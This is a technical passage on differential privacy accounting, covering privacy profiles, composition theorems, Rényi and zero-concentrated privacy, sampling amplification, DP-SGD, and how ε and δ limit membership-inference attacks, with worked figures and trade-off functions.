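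| ε | Randomised response, p = 3/4 | Laplace noise, scale 1/ln 3 | Gaussian noise, σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The Gaussian mechanism has the smallest δ of the three at ε = 1 but the largest at ε = ln 3, so a comparison at a single ε could favour either kind of noise. Kifer and colleagues likewise say that studying one point of the curve gives little information about the whole.

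Two mechanisms can also share an (ε, δ) pair but have different profiles. As ε grows, δ(ε) for a given pair of datasets falls towards the probability of an infinite loss. A mechanism that publishes each record with probability 10⁻⁶ has δ(ε) = 10⁻⁶ for every ε. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8.06 on a count has the same δ at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 1 its δ is below 10⁻¹⁶.

A profile never increases with ε. Balle and colleagues also prove that it is convex when plotted against e^ε, so a straight line between two valid points on that graph stays in the valid region. For example, the Gaussian mechanism in the table satisfies the definition with δ = 0.227 at e^ε = 1 and δ = 0.011 at e^ε = 3. These two values alone imply that δ = 0.119 is valid at e^ε = 2, although the smallest valid δ there is 0.044.

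For a single pair of datasets, the slope of the profile gives the tail of the privacy loss. Differentiating the integral form with respect to ε gives

Pr[Z > ε] = δ(ε) − δ′(ε),

where δ′(ε) is the slope, which is negative or zero. The tail exceeds δ by exactly the steepness of the profile. For randomised response with ε₀ = 1.01, the slope at ε = 1 is about −0.726, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.733 in the tail.

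With ε ≥ 0, this equation recovers only the positive part of the loss distribution. Chourasia, Javaid and Sikdar (2024), in *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy*, extend the profile of a pair to negative ε, where it contains the same information as the profile with the datasets swapped. The extended profile and the distribution of Z then determine each other. Chourasia and colleagues also recognise the integral of the tail as a Laplace transform, which lets them convert between the profile and other descriptions of the loss.

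## Adding up privacy loss over many analyses

Data holders usually analyze the same data more than once. A census office publishes thousands of tables from the same records, and a program that trains a model uses its data at every step. *Composition* means running several mechanisms on the same data and accounting for their joint leakage. Privacy losses are logarithms of probability ratios, so the losses from separate analyses add up. The largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of analyses, k, but totals near that maximum are extremely rare.

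### Why losses add

Suppose the holder runs mechanisms M₁ to M_k on one dataset, with fresh randomness each time, and publishes the outputs y₁ to y_k. The outputs are independent, so the probability of the whole list is a product, and the logarithm of the ratio under x and x′ is a sum:

f(y₁, …, y_k) = f₁(y₁) + … + f_k(y_k).

The total loss Z is therefore Z₁ + … + Z_k, where the Z_j are independent. The distribution of such a sum is the *convolution* of the separate distributions. For two mechanisms with discrete losses,

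Pr[Z₁ + Z₂ = s] = Σ Pr[Z₁ = a] · Pr[Z₂ = s − a],

where the sum runs over all values a of the first loss. For two randomised answers with ε = ln 3, this gives total losses of 2 ln 3, 0 and −2 ln 3 with probabilities 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16. With Gaussian noise, the total is again normal, and the means and variances add. Publishing k counts with variance kσ² therefore leaks exactly as much as publishing one count with variance σ².

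Analysts usually look at one result before they choose the next question. The probability of the whole list of results is then a product of conditional probabilities, so the losses still add. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) show this with Bayes' rule in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*. But the distribution of Z₂ now depends on y₁, so the losses are no longer independent and a plain convolution may be wrong.

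When mechanisms can depend on earlier outputs, researchers bound each later mechanism's loss for every possible earlier output. If the second mechanism's loss is at most 0.1 whatever the first one outputs, 0.1 can safely be added to the total. To bound the whole loss distribution, they use a *dominating pair*, two fixed distributions whose δ is at least as large as the mechanism's at every ε, for all neighbouring datasets and all earlier outputs. The pairs' loss distributions can then be convolved as if the losses were independent, which gives a valid bound for the adaptive sequence.

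An analyst may also want to choose the amount of noise in response to earlier results. A *privacy filter* allows this by stopping the analysis before it exceeds a preset budget. For Gaussian noise, let μ be the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Koskela and colleagues prove that if the sum of μ² over the analyses never exceeds B², the sequence is at least as private as a single Gaussian mechanism with μ = B. They also kept a separate budget for each record and dropped each record once its budget was used up. When they trained a neural network this way, its accuracy fell more for some subgroups than for others.

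### Basic composition

Under *basic composition*, if the privacy loss Z_j of each analysis is at most ε_j, the total loss is at most the sum of the ε_j. When δ is positive, the δ values add as well. For example, 100 analyses at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 10. The rule also applies to the combined publications of organisations that hold data on the same people, even if they do not coordinate.

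With δ = 0 there is no better general rule. Steinke considers k counts with Laplace noise, where each count is 1 higher under x than under x′. The total loss reaches kε only when every noise value is positive, which for k = 100 has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The figure of 10 is therefore correct, but a loss that large will never occur in practice.

### A sharper bound from concentration

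When δ is positive, it is enough to show that the total loss Z rarely exceeds some smaller ε′. Approximating Z as normal, using the central limit theorem, can give an error of order 1/√k for k analyses. For 100 analyses that is 0.1, far too large when δ is 10⁻⁶. Steinke instead bounds the average of e^(tZ) for t > 0, which gives large losses extra weight.

For a single ε-differentially private mechanism, the loss lies between −ε and ε. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded variables, gives for every t

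E[e^(tZ_j)] ≤ exp(t · E[Z_j] + t²ε²/2).

When t = −1, the left side equals 1 by the change-of-distribution rule, so the mean of Z_j is at most ε²/2. Substituting this bound into the lemma gives E[e^(tZ_j)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ε²/2) for t > 0.

The average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, so the total loss satisfies

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ), with ρ = kε²/2.

Whenever Z exceeds ε′, e^(t(Z − ε′)) is more than 1. The probability of that event is therefore at most exp(t(t + 1)ρ − tε′). The choice t = (ε′ − ρ)/(2ρ) turns this into exp(−(ε′ − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives

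ε′ = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

This is the *advanced composition* theorem. For 100 analyses at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 5.8, compared with 10 under basic composition. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's original version from 2010 has kε(e^ε − 1) as its first term, which gives a total of 6.3. For 30 or fewer analyses at these values, basic composition gives the smaller ε and needs no δ.

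Steinke shows that if each mechanism has its own δ_j, the same formula holds with the sum of the δ_j added to the final δ. The theorem also covers adaptive sequences.

For a fixed total ε and δ over k questions, the noise on each answer must grow with k under basic composition, but only with √k under advanced composition. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan proved that the √k growth is unavoidable when k is large enough. Their proof measures how strongly the published answers correlate with each person's record. Accurate answers to many questions make the total correlation large, while differential privacy keeps each person's share of it small.

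### Optimal composition

The concentration bound is convenient but not the best possible. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the exact answer by identifying the worst mechanism that satisfies a given ε and δ. Its loss has three possible values:

| Loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| ∞ | δ |
| ε | (1 − δ) · e^ε/(1 + e^ε) |
| −ε | (1 − δ) · 1/(1 + e^ε) |

With probability δ, the worst-case mechanism reveals which of two neighbouring datasets it was given. Otherwise, it uses randomised response. For any other (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism and any pair of neighbouring datasets, some post-processing of the worst-case mechanism's output reproduces the other mechanism's output distributions on both datasets. Post-processing cannot increase δ, so k runs of the worst-case mechanism leak at least as much as any k mechanisms with the same parameters.

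The total loss of k runs is easy to describe. It is infinite with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^k. Otherwise, if ℓ of the runs have a positive loss, the total is (2ℓ − k)ε, and ℓ follows a binomial distribution. Applying the exact formula for δ to this distribution gives the smallest δ′ that is valid for every such sequence:

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^k · (1 − Σ Pr[ℓ] · max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2ℓ − k)ε))).

For 100 analyses with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the total ε′ is about 4.8 at δ′ = 10⁻⁶. The total loss exceeds ε′ only if at least 74 of the 100 losses are positive, and the expected number is 52.5. If each analysis instead has δ = 10⁻⁸, infinite losses add 10⁻⁶ to δ′, raising it to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ at ε′ = 4.8.

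When the analyses have different ε values, the total can take up to 2^k values instead of k + 1. For 100 analyses, 2^k is more than 10³⁰. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact optimum is then #P-complete, even if every δ is zero. It is therefore among the hardest counting problems, which have no known fast algorithm. They also showed how to approximate the optimum as closely as desired in polynomial time.

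Optimal composition gives the best bound possible from the mechanisms' ε and δ alone, but knowing more about the mechanisms can give a tighter one. Suppose a data holder publishes 100 counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 42. The total privacy loss is normally distributed, and the exact formula gives ε ≈ 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Each count satisfies the definition with ε ≈ 0.11 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the data holder uses only these two numbers for each count, even optimal composition gives a total ε above 5.

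### Zero-concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

The *moment generating function* of Z is the average of e^(tZ), as a function of t. A data holder can keep a bound on this function for each mechanism and convert to ε and δ only at the end.

*Zero-concentrated differential privacy*, or zCDP, does this with a single number ρ. Bun and Steinke define it in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* by requiring, for all neighbouring datasets and all t > 0,

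E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t + 1)ρ).

The right side is the moment generating function of a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Gaussian noise therefore meets the condition with equality at ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and pure ε-differential privacy implies it with ρ = ε²/2. Multiplying the bounds for several mechanisms adds their ρ values, and this remains true for adaptive sequences. The last step of the advanced composition proof then gives

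ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) for every δ > 0.

That step counts every loss Z above ε in full. A tighter conversion bounds the weight 1 − e^(ε−Z) instead, which lowers the total ε for 100 analyses, each with ε = 0.1, from 5.8 to 5.2.

The table compares the noise needed on each of 100 counts for a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, when one person can change every count by 1.

| Noise and method of accounting | Standard deviation per count |
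|---|---|
| Laplace, basic composition | 141 |
| Laplace, advanced composition | 76 |
| Gaussian, zCDP with the simple conversion | 53 |
| Gaussian, exact formula | 42 |

zCDP is too strict for some useful mechanisms. If the loss is infinite with any positive probability, the average of e^(tZ) is infinite too. An accurate histogram over a very large set of possible values shows the cost. Under zCDP, the number of records it needs grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible values, while under approximate differential privacy it need not grow at all. Bun and Steinke therefore also define a version that sets aside events of probability δ.

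*Rényi differential privacy*, which Mironov introduced in 2017, bounds the moment generating function at one point at a time. A mechanism satisfies it at order α > 1 with bound r if

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)r).

The name comes from the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that equals the smallest valid r for that pair. Bounds at the same order add under composition. A mechanism is ρ-zCDP exactly when r = αρ is valid at every order, but r can also follow a curve, which suits losses with heavier tails than a normal distribution. A bound r at order α gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any ε ≥ r, with

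δ = e^(−(α−1)(ε−r)) · (1/α) · (1 − 1/α)^(α−1).

Users calculate δ for many orders α and keep the smallest value. The factors after the exponential come from the tighter conversion and make δ about 70 times smaller at α = 26.

### Numerical accounting

A moment bound at one order still discards information. Numerical accountants keep an approximation of the whole loss distribution. Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022), in *Connect the Dots*, set out the method in four steps:

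1. Find a dominating pair for each mechanism.
2. Replace its loss distribution with one on a finite grid, such as the multiples of 0.001, that never understates δ.
3. Convolve the grid distributions to get the distribution of the total.
4. Apply the exact formula to the total to read off δ for any ε.

A direct convolution of two grids of n points takes about n² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform reduces this to on the order of n log n operations, because it turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. For k runs of the same mechanism, the program transforms the grid once, raises each entry to the power k and transforms back. A shared grid also avoids the 2^k totals that make the exact problem hard, since most of them round to the same points.

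Most of the error comes from the second step. The simplest safe method rounds every loss up to the next grid point. With a spacing of 0.001, rounding up adds about 0.0005 per analysis on average, so after 1,000 analyses the total is too high by about 0.5. A finer grid reduces the error but takes longer to process.

Doroshenko and colleagues found a better way to round. They calculate the exact δ at each grid point and connect these values with straight lines on a graph of δ against e^ε. The true curve is convex, so the lines never fall below it. The lines also correspond to a loss distribution on the grid. No other safe estimate on the same grid is lower. In effect, the method splits the probability of each loss between the two nearest grid points, and the upward and downward errors nearly cancel. In the example with 1,000 analyses, the error in the mean falls from about 0.5 to about 0.0001.

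The third step uses a finite range and limited precision, which can affect the result when δ is extremely small. A program can also round so that it never overstates δ, which gives a lower bound. If this is close to the upper bound obtained by rounding the other way, a more precise calculation can improve the upper bound only slightly.

### Amplification by sampling

A mechanism leaks less about a person if it runs on a random sample that may not include them. Suppose each record enters the sample independently with probability p, which is called *Poisson sampling*, and the attacker does not learn who was in it. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, running M on the sample is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

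ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ.

To see why, let x contain a record that x′ lacks. For a set S of outputs, let a be the probability of S when the sample omits the record and b the probability when it includes it. Under x′ the probability of S is a. Under x it is (1 − p)a + pb. The other records enter the sample independently of this one, so b ≤ e^ε · a + δ, and

(1 − p)a + pb ≤ (1 + p(e^ε − 1)) · a + pδ.

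A similar calculation covers the reverse order. With p = 1%, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, sampling gives ε′ ≈ 0.017 and δ′ = 10⁻⁸. Sampling reduces ε by a smaller factor when the original guarantee is weak. For the same p, ε = 10 falls only to about 5.4.

This proof uses the add-or-remove relation. If the sample has a fixed size, leaving one record out means putting another in, so M must satisfy the definition under replacement, and the result also holds under replacement. There must be some independence in which records are sampled. A program that uses the whole dataset with probability p and no data otherwise gains no meaningful privacy from sampling, because an informative output shows that everyone was included.

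The rule can also convert an entire privacy profile. When x contains the extra record, the sampled mechanism's δ at ε′ is exactly p times the original mechanism's δ at ε. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses this kind of conversion for arbitrary mechanisms and reports that converting the profile is more numerically stable than converting the loss distribution.

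### Private gradient descent

DP-SGD combines sampling, noise and composition. At each step, the program shortens every gradient g in the batch to g/max(1, ‖g‖/C), where C is the length limit, and updates the model's parameters θ to

θ − (η/b) · (sum of shortened gradients + σC · ξ),

where η sets the size of the step, b is the batch size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal noise.

Under add-or-remove, one record changes the sum by at most C. Measured in units of C along the direction of that change, the noisy sum follows a normal distribution with variance σ² and mean 0 without the record, or mean 1 with it. Poisson sampling mixes the two cases, so the loss at y is

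ln(1 − p + p · e^((2y−1)/(2σ²))).

With p = 1% and σ = 2, the loss at y = 6, three standard deviations out, is only 0.03.

The next batch's gradients depend on the updated model, so the sequence is adaptive. The accountant uses a dominating pair that is valid for every possible model and assumes the attacker sees the model after each step. Tighter bounds exist for releasing only the final model, but they require restrictive assumptions, such as a convex training loss.

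For a whole order α, the Rényi bound for one step has a simple formula. By the change-of-distribution rule, the average of e^((α−1)Z) equals the average of (1 − p + pR)^α under x′, where R is the density ratio without sampling. The average of R^j is e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)), so expanding the power gives

Σ (α choose j) · (1 − p)^(α−j) · p^j · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)), with j from 0 to α.

At α = 26, p = 1% and σ = 2, this gives r ≈ 0.0004 per step and 0.40 over 1,000 steps. The table shows the final ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ under three methods.

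| Accounting for 1,000 steps with p = 1% and σ = 2 | Total ε |
|---|---|
| zCDP, ignoring the sampling | 208 |
| (ε, δ) for each step, then the sampling rule and advanced composition | 26 |
| Rényi bound for the sampled step, converted once at the end | 0.78 |

The second method first summarises each sampled step by ε ≈ 0.11 and a tiny δ. Advanced composition must then treat losses of that size as common, although a typical loss is about 0.005. Steinke calls it redundant to use tail bounds twice, once for each step and again for the total. Abadi and colleagues avoided this in 2016 with their "moments accountant", which researchers later recognised as a form of Rényi accounting. All these figures assume that the program's batch sampling matches the analysis.

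### Advances in 2026

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which is inconvenient for training, so many programs shuffle the data instead. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem and *random allocation* as the leading replacement for Poisson sampling. In random allocation, each record takes part in a fixed number of steps, chosen at random and independently of the other records.

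Random allocation, in which a record enters exactly one of t steps, needs a different calculation because the probability of the outputs under x is an average over the t possible steps. The accountant must therefore average the probability ratios, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms. These ratios cover such a wide range that an evenly spaced grid is impractical. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* uses a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles, and applies the Fourier transform within each band.

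The paper tests this on private training where each user sends only a few blocks of the gradient. The previous method typically needed more than an hour to find the final ε to within 0.05. The new one computed the allocation's loss distribution in 0.012 seconds and lowered the bound on ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ from 0.985 to 0.92 with the same noise. With Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings, so the more even batches need not weaken privacy. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) gives bounds for training methods that correlate the noise between steps.

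Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that a Rényi bound can give a smaller final ε than an accountant that tracks the whole loss distribution, contrary to what researchers generally expect. This happens with fixed-size batches under the replacement relation, for some but not all choices of noise, batch size and number of steps. An accountant that tracks the whole distribution needs a single dominating pair that is valid at every ε. None of the natural candidates is valid at every ε in this setting, so the accountant combines two of them into a pair that can be worse than any real case. A Rényi bound only needs a pair that is worst at one order α, and Bok derives such a pair. Both calculations give valid upper bounds, so a developer can run both and report the smaller ε.

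## What an attacker can learn at a given ε and δ

Accounting programs reduce a long series of analyses to one ε and one δ. To judge whether those numbers are small enough, a data holder needs to know how successful an attack could be. The simplest attack to analyse is *membership inference*, in which an attacker uses the output to decide whether the data included a particular person.

### Membership inference as a test

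Let x be a dataset that contains the person's record, and let x′ be the same dataset without it. The attacker knows both datasets and how the mechanism works, but not which dataset the holder used. After seeing the output, the attacker guesses "in" or "out". The *true-positive rate* is the probability of guessing "in" when the holder used x, and the *false-positive rate* is the probability of guessing "in" when the holder used x′.

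Let S be the set of outputs after which the attacker guesses "in". The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(x) ∈ S] and the false-positive rate is Pr[M(x′) ∈ S], so the definition of differential privacy gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

Applying the definition to the outputs outside S, with the datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε · (1 − true-positive rate) + δ.

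Both limits also hold for an attacker whose guess is partly random, because guessing is post-processing. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate of at most about 2.7%.

If "in" and "out" are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's accuracy A is the average of the true-positive rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate. Adding the two limits gives 2A ≤ e^ε · 2(1 − A) + 2δ, and therefore

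A ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The table shows the limits for δ = 0. A δ of 10⁻⁶ would raise each figure by at most one in a million.

| ε | Best accuracy with even prior odds | True positives at 1% false positives | True positives at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 on its own therefore rules out almost nothing. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* points out that a mechanism comes near the limits ε sets only if it uses its whole privacy budget to reveal one person's information. Most systems spread a large budget over many statistics, so their real risk is lower, but ε alone does not show by how much.

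### Why thresholding the privacy loss is the best test

The limits above apply to all mechanisms with a given ε and δ. For a particular mechanism, the best attack is to guess "in" whenever the privacy loss of the output is above some threshold t. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

To prove this, write P and Q for the distributions of M(x) and M(x′). Let B be the set of outputs with a loss above t, and let S be any other set with Q(S) ≤ Q(B). The quantity P(y) − e^t · Q(y) is positive for every output in B and zero or negative for every other output. Its sum over a set is therefore largest for B:

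P(B) − e^t · Q(B) ≥ P(S) − e^t · Q(S).

Rearranging gives P(B) − P(S) ≥ e^t · (Q(B) − Q(S)). The right side is at least zero, so B's true-positive rate is at least as high as S's.

When several outputs have the same loss, the attacker may need to randomise the guess to reach a chosen false-positive rate. For example, in randomised response with ε = ln 3, suppose a person's true answer is "yes" under x and "no" under x′. An attacker who guesses x after every "yes" output has a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. To reduce the false-positive rate to 10%, the attacker guesses x after a random 40% of "yes" outputs, which lowers the true-positive rate to 30%. Both results reach the limit for ε = ln 3.

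With even prior odds, the best threshold is a loss of zero, which means guessing whichever dataset makes the output more likely. This maximises the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, often called the attacker's *advantage*. The maximum is δ(0), the value of the privacy profile at ε = 0, so the best accuracy is (1 + δ(0))/2. That accuracy is 75% for randomised response at ε = ln 3, 71% for Laplace noise with the same ε, and 61% for Gaussian noise with σ² = 3 on a count of 417 or 418. In the Gaussian case, the best attack is to check whether the published number is above 417.5.

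### What average accuracy leaves out

Two mechanisms can allow an attacker the same accuracy but differ greatly in what they reveal in individual cases. If a mechanism publishes a person's record with probability 1%, the attacker's accuracy is at best 50.5%, the same as under randomised response with ε = 0.02. Randomised response never gives the attacker more than a faint hint, whereas random publication makes the attacker certain in one case out of a hundred.

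The difference appears at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of zero, an attacker has a true-positive rate of 1% against random publication and zero against randomised response. Someone who wants to blackmail or prosecute a few people may care about being right in those cases, not about average accuracy.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, by Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith, raises a related objection to the testing interpretation. People often paraphrase that interpretation as "the test gives nearly the same answer whether or not the person is in the data". This paraphrase also describes the guarantee with ε = 0, which is useful only if δ is large enough to let a mechanism publish a random person's record. The objection is valid against the paraphrase, but the formula with e^ε allows a much smaller δ, which rules out such a mechanism.

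Their other objection is that an early version of the testing result, by Wasserman and Zhou, assumed that people's records are statistically independent. Kifer and colleagues later removed this assumption. They showed that the same limit on true positives at each false-positive rate holds for an attacker who does not know the other records and believes that all the records follow some joint distribution, with any dependence between them.

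### How an output changes the attacker's beliefs

An attacker rarely starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output y multiplies the attacker's odds of x against x′ by P(y)/Q(y). This ratio is e to the power of the privacy loss, so when x is the real dataset, the output multiplies the odds by e^Z.

Suppose the attacker initially believes there is a 1% probability that a person has a certain illness, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, the output can raise the odds to at most 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%, or lower the probability to no less than about 0.34%. From the same starting point, the highest possible probability is 2.7% for ε = 1, 17% for ε = 3 and 97% for ε = 8.

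If 100 of 10,000 people are ill and everyone uses randomised response with ε = ln 3, then on average 75 ill people and 2,475 healthy people answer "yes". Only 2.9% of the people who answer "yes" are ill, so an attacker who has to make one guess about each person should still guess "healthy" every time, as before the survey. The attack that is 75% accurate with even odds therefore doesn't improve accuracy here, although the attacker can use the "yes" answers to choose whom to investigate further.

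With Gaussian noise the odds can rise by any factor, but large increases are rare. If σ² = 3 and the person is ill, half of all outputs leave the attacker's probability of illness at 1.2% or lower. About one output in twenty raises it above 2.9%, and one in a thousand raises it above 6.6%.

### Conclusions with and without the person's data

In these calculations, the attacker already knows everybody else's data, so any change in belief comes from the one unknown record. An attacker who knows less also learns about other people from the output, and this can change beliefs about someone who is not in the dataset. For example, an insurer may raise every smoker's premium after a study of smoking and lung disease.

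The right test of privacy compares what the attacker concludes from the actual output with what the same attacker would have concluded if the holder had not used the person's data. Comparing beliefs before and after publication is the wrong test, because no useful mechanism can prevent all changes in belief for every possible prior belief. Kazan and colleagues describe two alternatives, which assume either that the attacker knows all the other records or that people's records are independent. Both restrict the attacker, whereas the comparison with and without the person's data works for any prior belief.

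Kasiviswanathan and Smith formalise an interpretation of differential privacy by Dwork and McSherry. They compare the attacker's posterior distribution, meaning the attacker's beliefs after seeing the output, when the person's real record is used and when a fixed default replaces it. Under pure differential privacy, the probabilities of any conclusion in the two cases differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). One factor of e^ε comes from the probability of the output given a particular dataset. The other comes from the overall probability of the output, which is the divisor in Bayes' rule.

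Kifer and colleagues remove the second factor by choosing a different replacement. They draw the substitute record at random from what the attacker would believe about the person after learning everyone else's data. From the attacker's point of view, the substitution leaves the overall probability of each output unchanged, so only one factor of e^ε remains. For example, an insurer might put Alice's risk of lung disease at 20% after seeing a study that used such a substitute. If the study had used her real record instead, with ε = 0.1, the insurer's estimate would be between 18.1% and 22.1%.

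### What changes when δ is positive

The pure guarantee holds even for an attacker with absurd beliefs, but this is not true with Gaussian noise. Kifer and colleagues give an example with 100 people, including a woman called Jessie, who are all Hispanic. The attacker is wrongly certain that the other 99 are not Hispanic and thinks there is a 1% chance that Jessie is. A mechanism adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the number of Hispanic people and publishes 101.3.

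The attacker believes the true count is either 0 or 1, and a noisy count of 101.3 is practically impossible in both cases. But it is about e^101 times as likely if the true count is 1 as if it is 0, so the attacker becomes almost certain that Jessie is Hispanic. If the holder had replaced Jessie's record with a substitute, the attacker's probability that Jessie is Hispanic would have stayed at 1%. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, it could have risen to 2.7% at most.

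A sensible attacker would conclude that the prior was wrong, not that Jessie is Hispanic. For positive δ, Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore require the guarantee to hold only when the data follow the attacker's prior. They prove that with probability at least 1 − 4√(nδ), the attacker's beliefs with and without a person's data have a statistical difference of at most e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ). This holds for all n people at once, provided δ is below (1 − e^(−ε))²/n.

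For small ε, that condition requires δ to be below about ε²/n, which is stricter than the usual rule that δ should be far below 1/n. With a million people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², no conclusion changes by more than about 35 percentage points, except with a probability of 0.4%. The theorem shows that approximate differential privacy is meaningful whatever background knowledge an attacker has, but it is too loose for choosing parameters. The limit exceeds 100 percentage points once ε is above about 0.23.

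Kifer and colleagues get more useful numbers from zCDP and its single parameter ρ. They consider the attacker's belief in the person's true record, and compare it with the belief under the random substitute. If the prior is correct, the probability that the first is at least e^ε times the second is at most

e^(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)) for every ε > ρ.

For 100 counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 42, ρ is about 0.028. The probability that the attacker's belief rises by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 or more is then at most 0.024%.

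### How one pair of ε and δ overstates the risk

Adding Gaussian noise with σ² = 3 to a count satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.011. These values allow an attack accuracy of up to 75%, but the best attack on this mechanism reaches only 61%. The table compares the true-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate the pair permits | Highest true-positive rate against the Gaussian noise |
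|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 31% | 24% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% |
| 50% | 84% | 72% |

The (ε, δ) pair is exact at false-positive rates of about 1.4%, where the attacker's threshold is a privacy loss of ln 3, and about 95%, where it is −ln 3. At all other rates below 100% the pair is too pessimistic, because the same guarantee also covers the worst-case mechanism from optimal composition, which reveals its input dataset with probability δ and otherwise uses randomised response.

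The gap is wider at the large ε values common in machine learning. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych et al., 2025) examines an image classifier that other researchers had trained with DP-SGD and reported at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an attack on this classifier can have a true-positive rate of at most 61%, but the (ε, δ) pair alone guarantees only an upper bound of 99.95%.

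### Trade-off functions

The remedy is to state the limit at every false-positive rate. The *trade-off function* f(α) of a pair of distributions is the lowest false-negative rate (1 minus the true-positive rate) any test can achieve with a false-positive rate of at most α. This f is not the privacy loss f(y). Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proposed defining privacy with trade-off functions in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). A mechanism satisfies *f-differential privacy* if, for all neighbouring datasets and every α, every test with a false-positive rate of at most α has a false-negative rate of at least f(α).

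Perfect privacy corresponds to f(α) = 1 − α, where the attacker can do no better than ignore the output. A single pair of ε and δ corresponds to

f(α) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)).

The last two terms are the two limits from the start of this section, and each is a straight line in α. Every other valid pair adds two more lines, and the highest line at each α gives the best available limit. The lines from the whole privacy profile trace the exact curve, so the profile and the trade-off function contain the same information.

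A theorem David Blackwell published in 1950 explains why only the trade-off function of the two distributions matters. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every α, some post-processing turns the second pair into the first. Two pairs with the same trade-off function can therefore each be turned into the other. Su concludes that any measure of privacy that respects post-processing must give them the same value.

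Rényi differential privacy, which bounds averages of powers of e^Z, does not have this property even if an analyst uses all its orders together. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on a count has at least as large a Rényi divergence at every order as randomised response with ε = 1, so by that measure it is never the more private of the two. Yet an attacker who starts with even odds and uses the best attack is right 69% of the time against the Gaussian noise and 73% of the time against randomised response.

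### Gaussian differential privacy

For Gaussian noise, one number describes the whole curve. A mechanism satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy* if telling apart its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with variance 1. For Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

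Let T(u) again be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The best attack at a false-positive rate α uses the threshold u for which T(u) = α. Its true-positive rate is T(u − μ), because the whole distribution lies μ higher under x. For σ² = 3, μ is 0.577. At α = 10%, u is 1.28 and the true-positive rate is T(1.28 − 0.577), or 24%, as in the table. The best accuracy with even odds is 1 − T(μ/2).

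When a data holder runs several such mechanisms, their values of μ² add up. The 100 counts with noise of standard deviation 42 have μ = 10/42 ≈ 0.24, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 55%. The corresponding pair, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, gives a looser bound of 73%.

The same curve also fits many mechanisms besides a single addition of Gaussian noise. The total loss over many small steps is nearly normal, so DP-SGD's trade-off function is usually close to this curve. Gomez and colleagues propose a reporting procedure based on this, in which an accounting program computes the mechanism's trade-off function, then finds the smallest μ whose curve lies nowhere above it. The resulting guarantee is valid, so it does not understate the risk.

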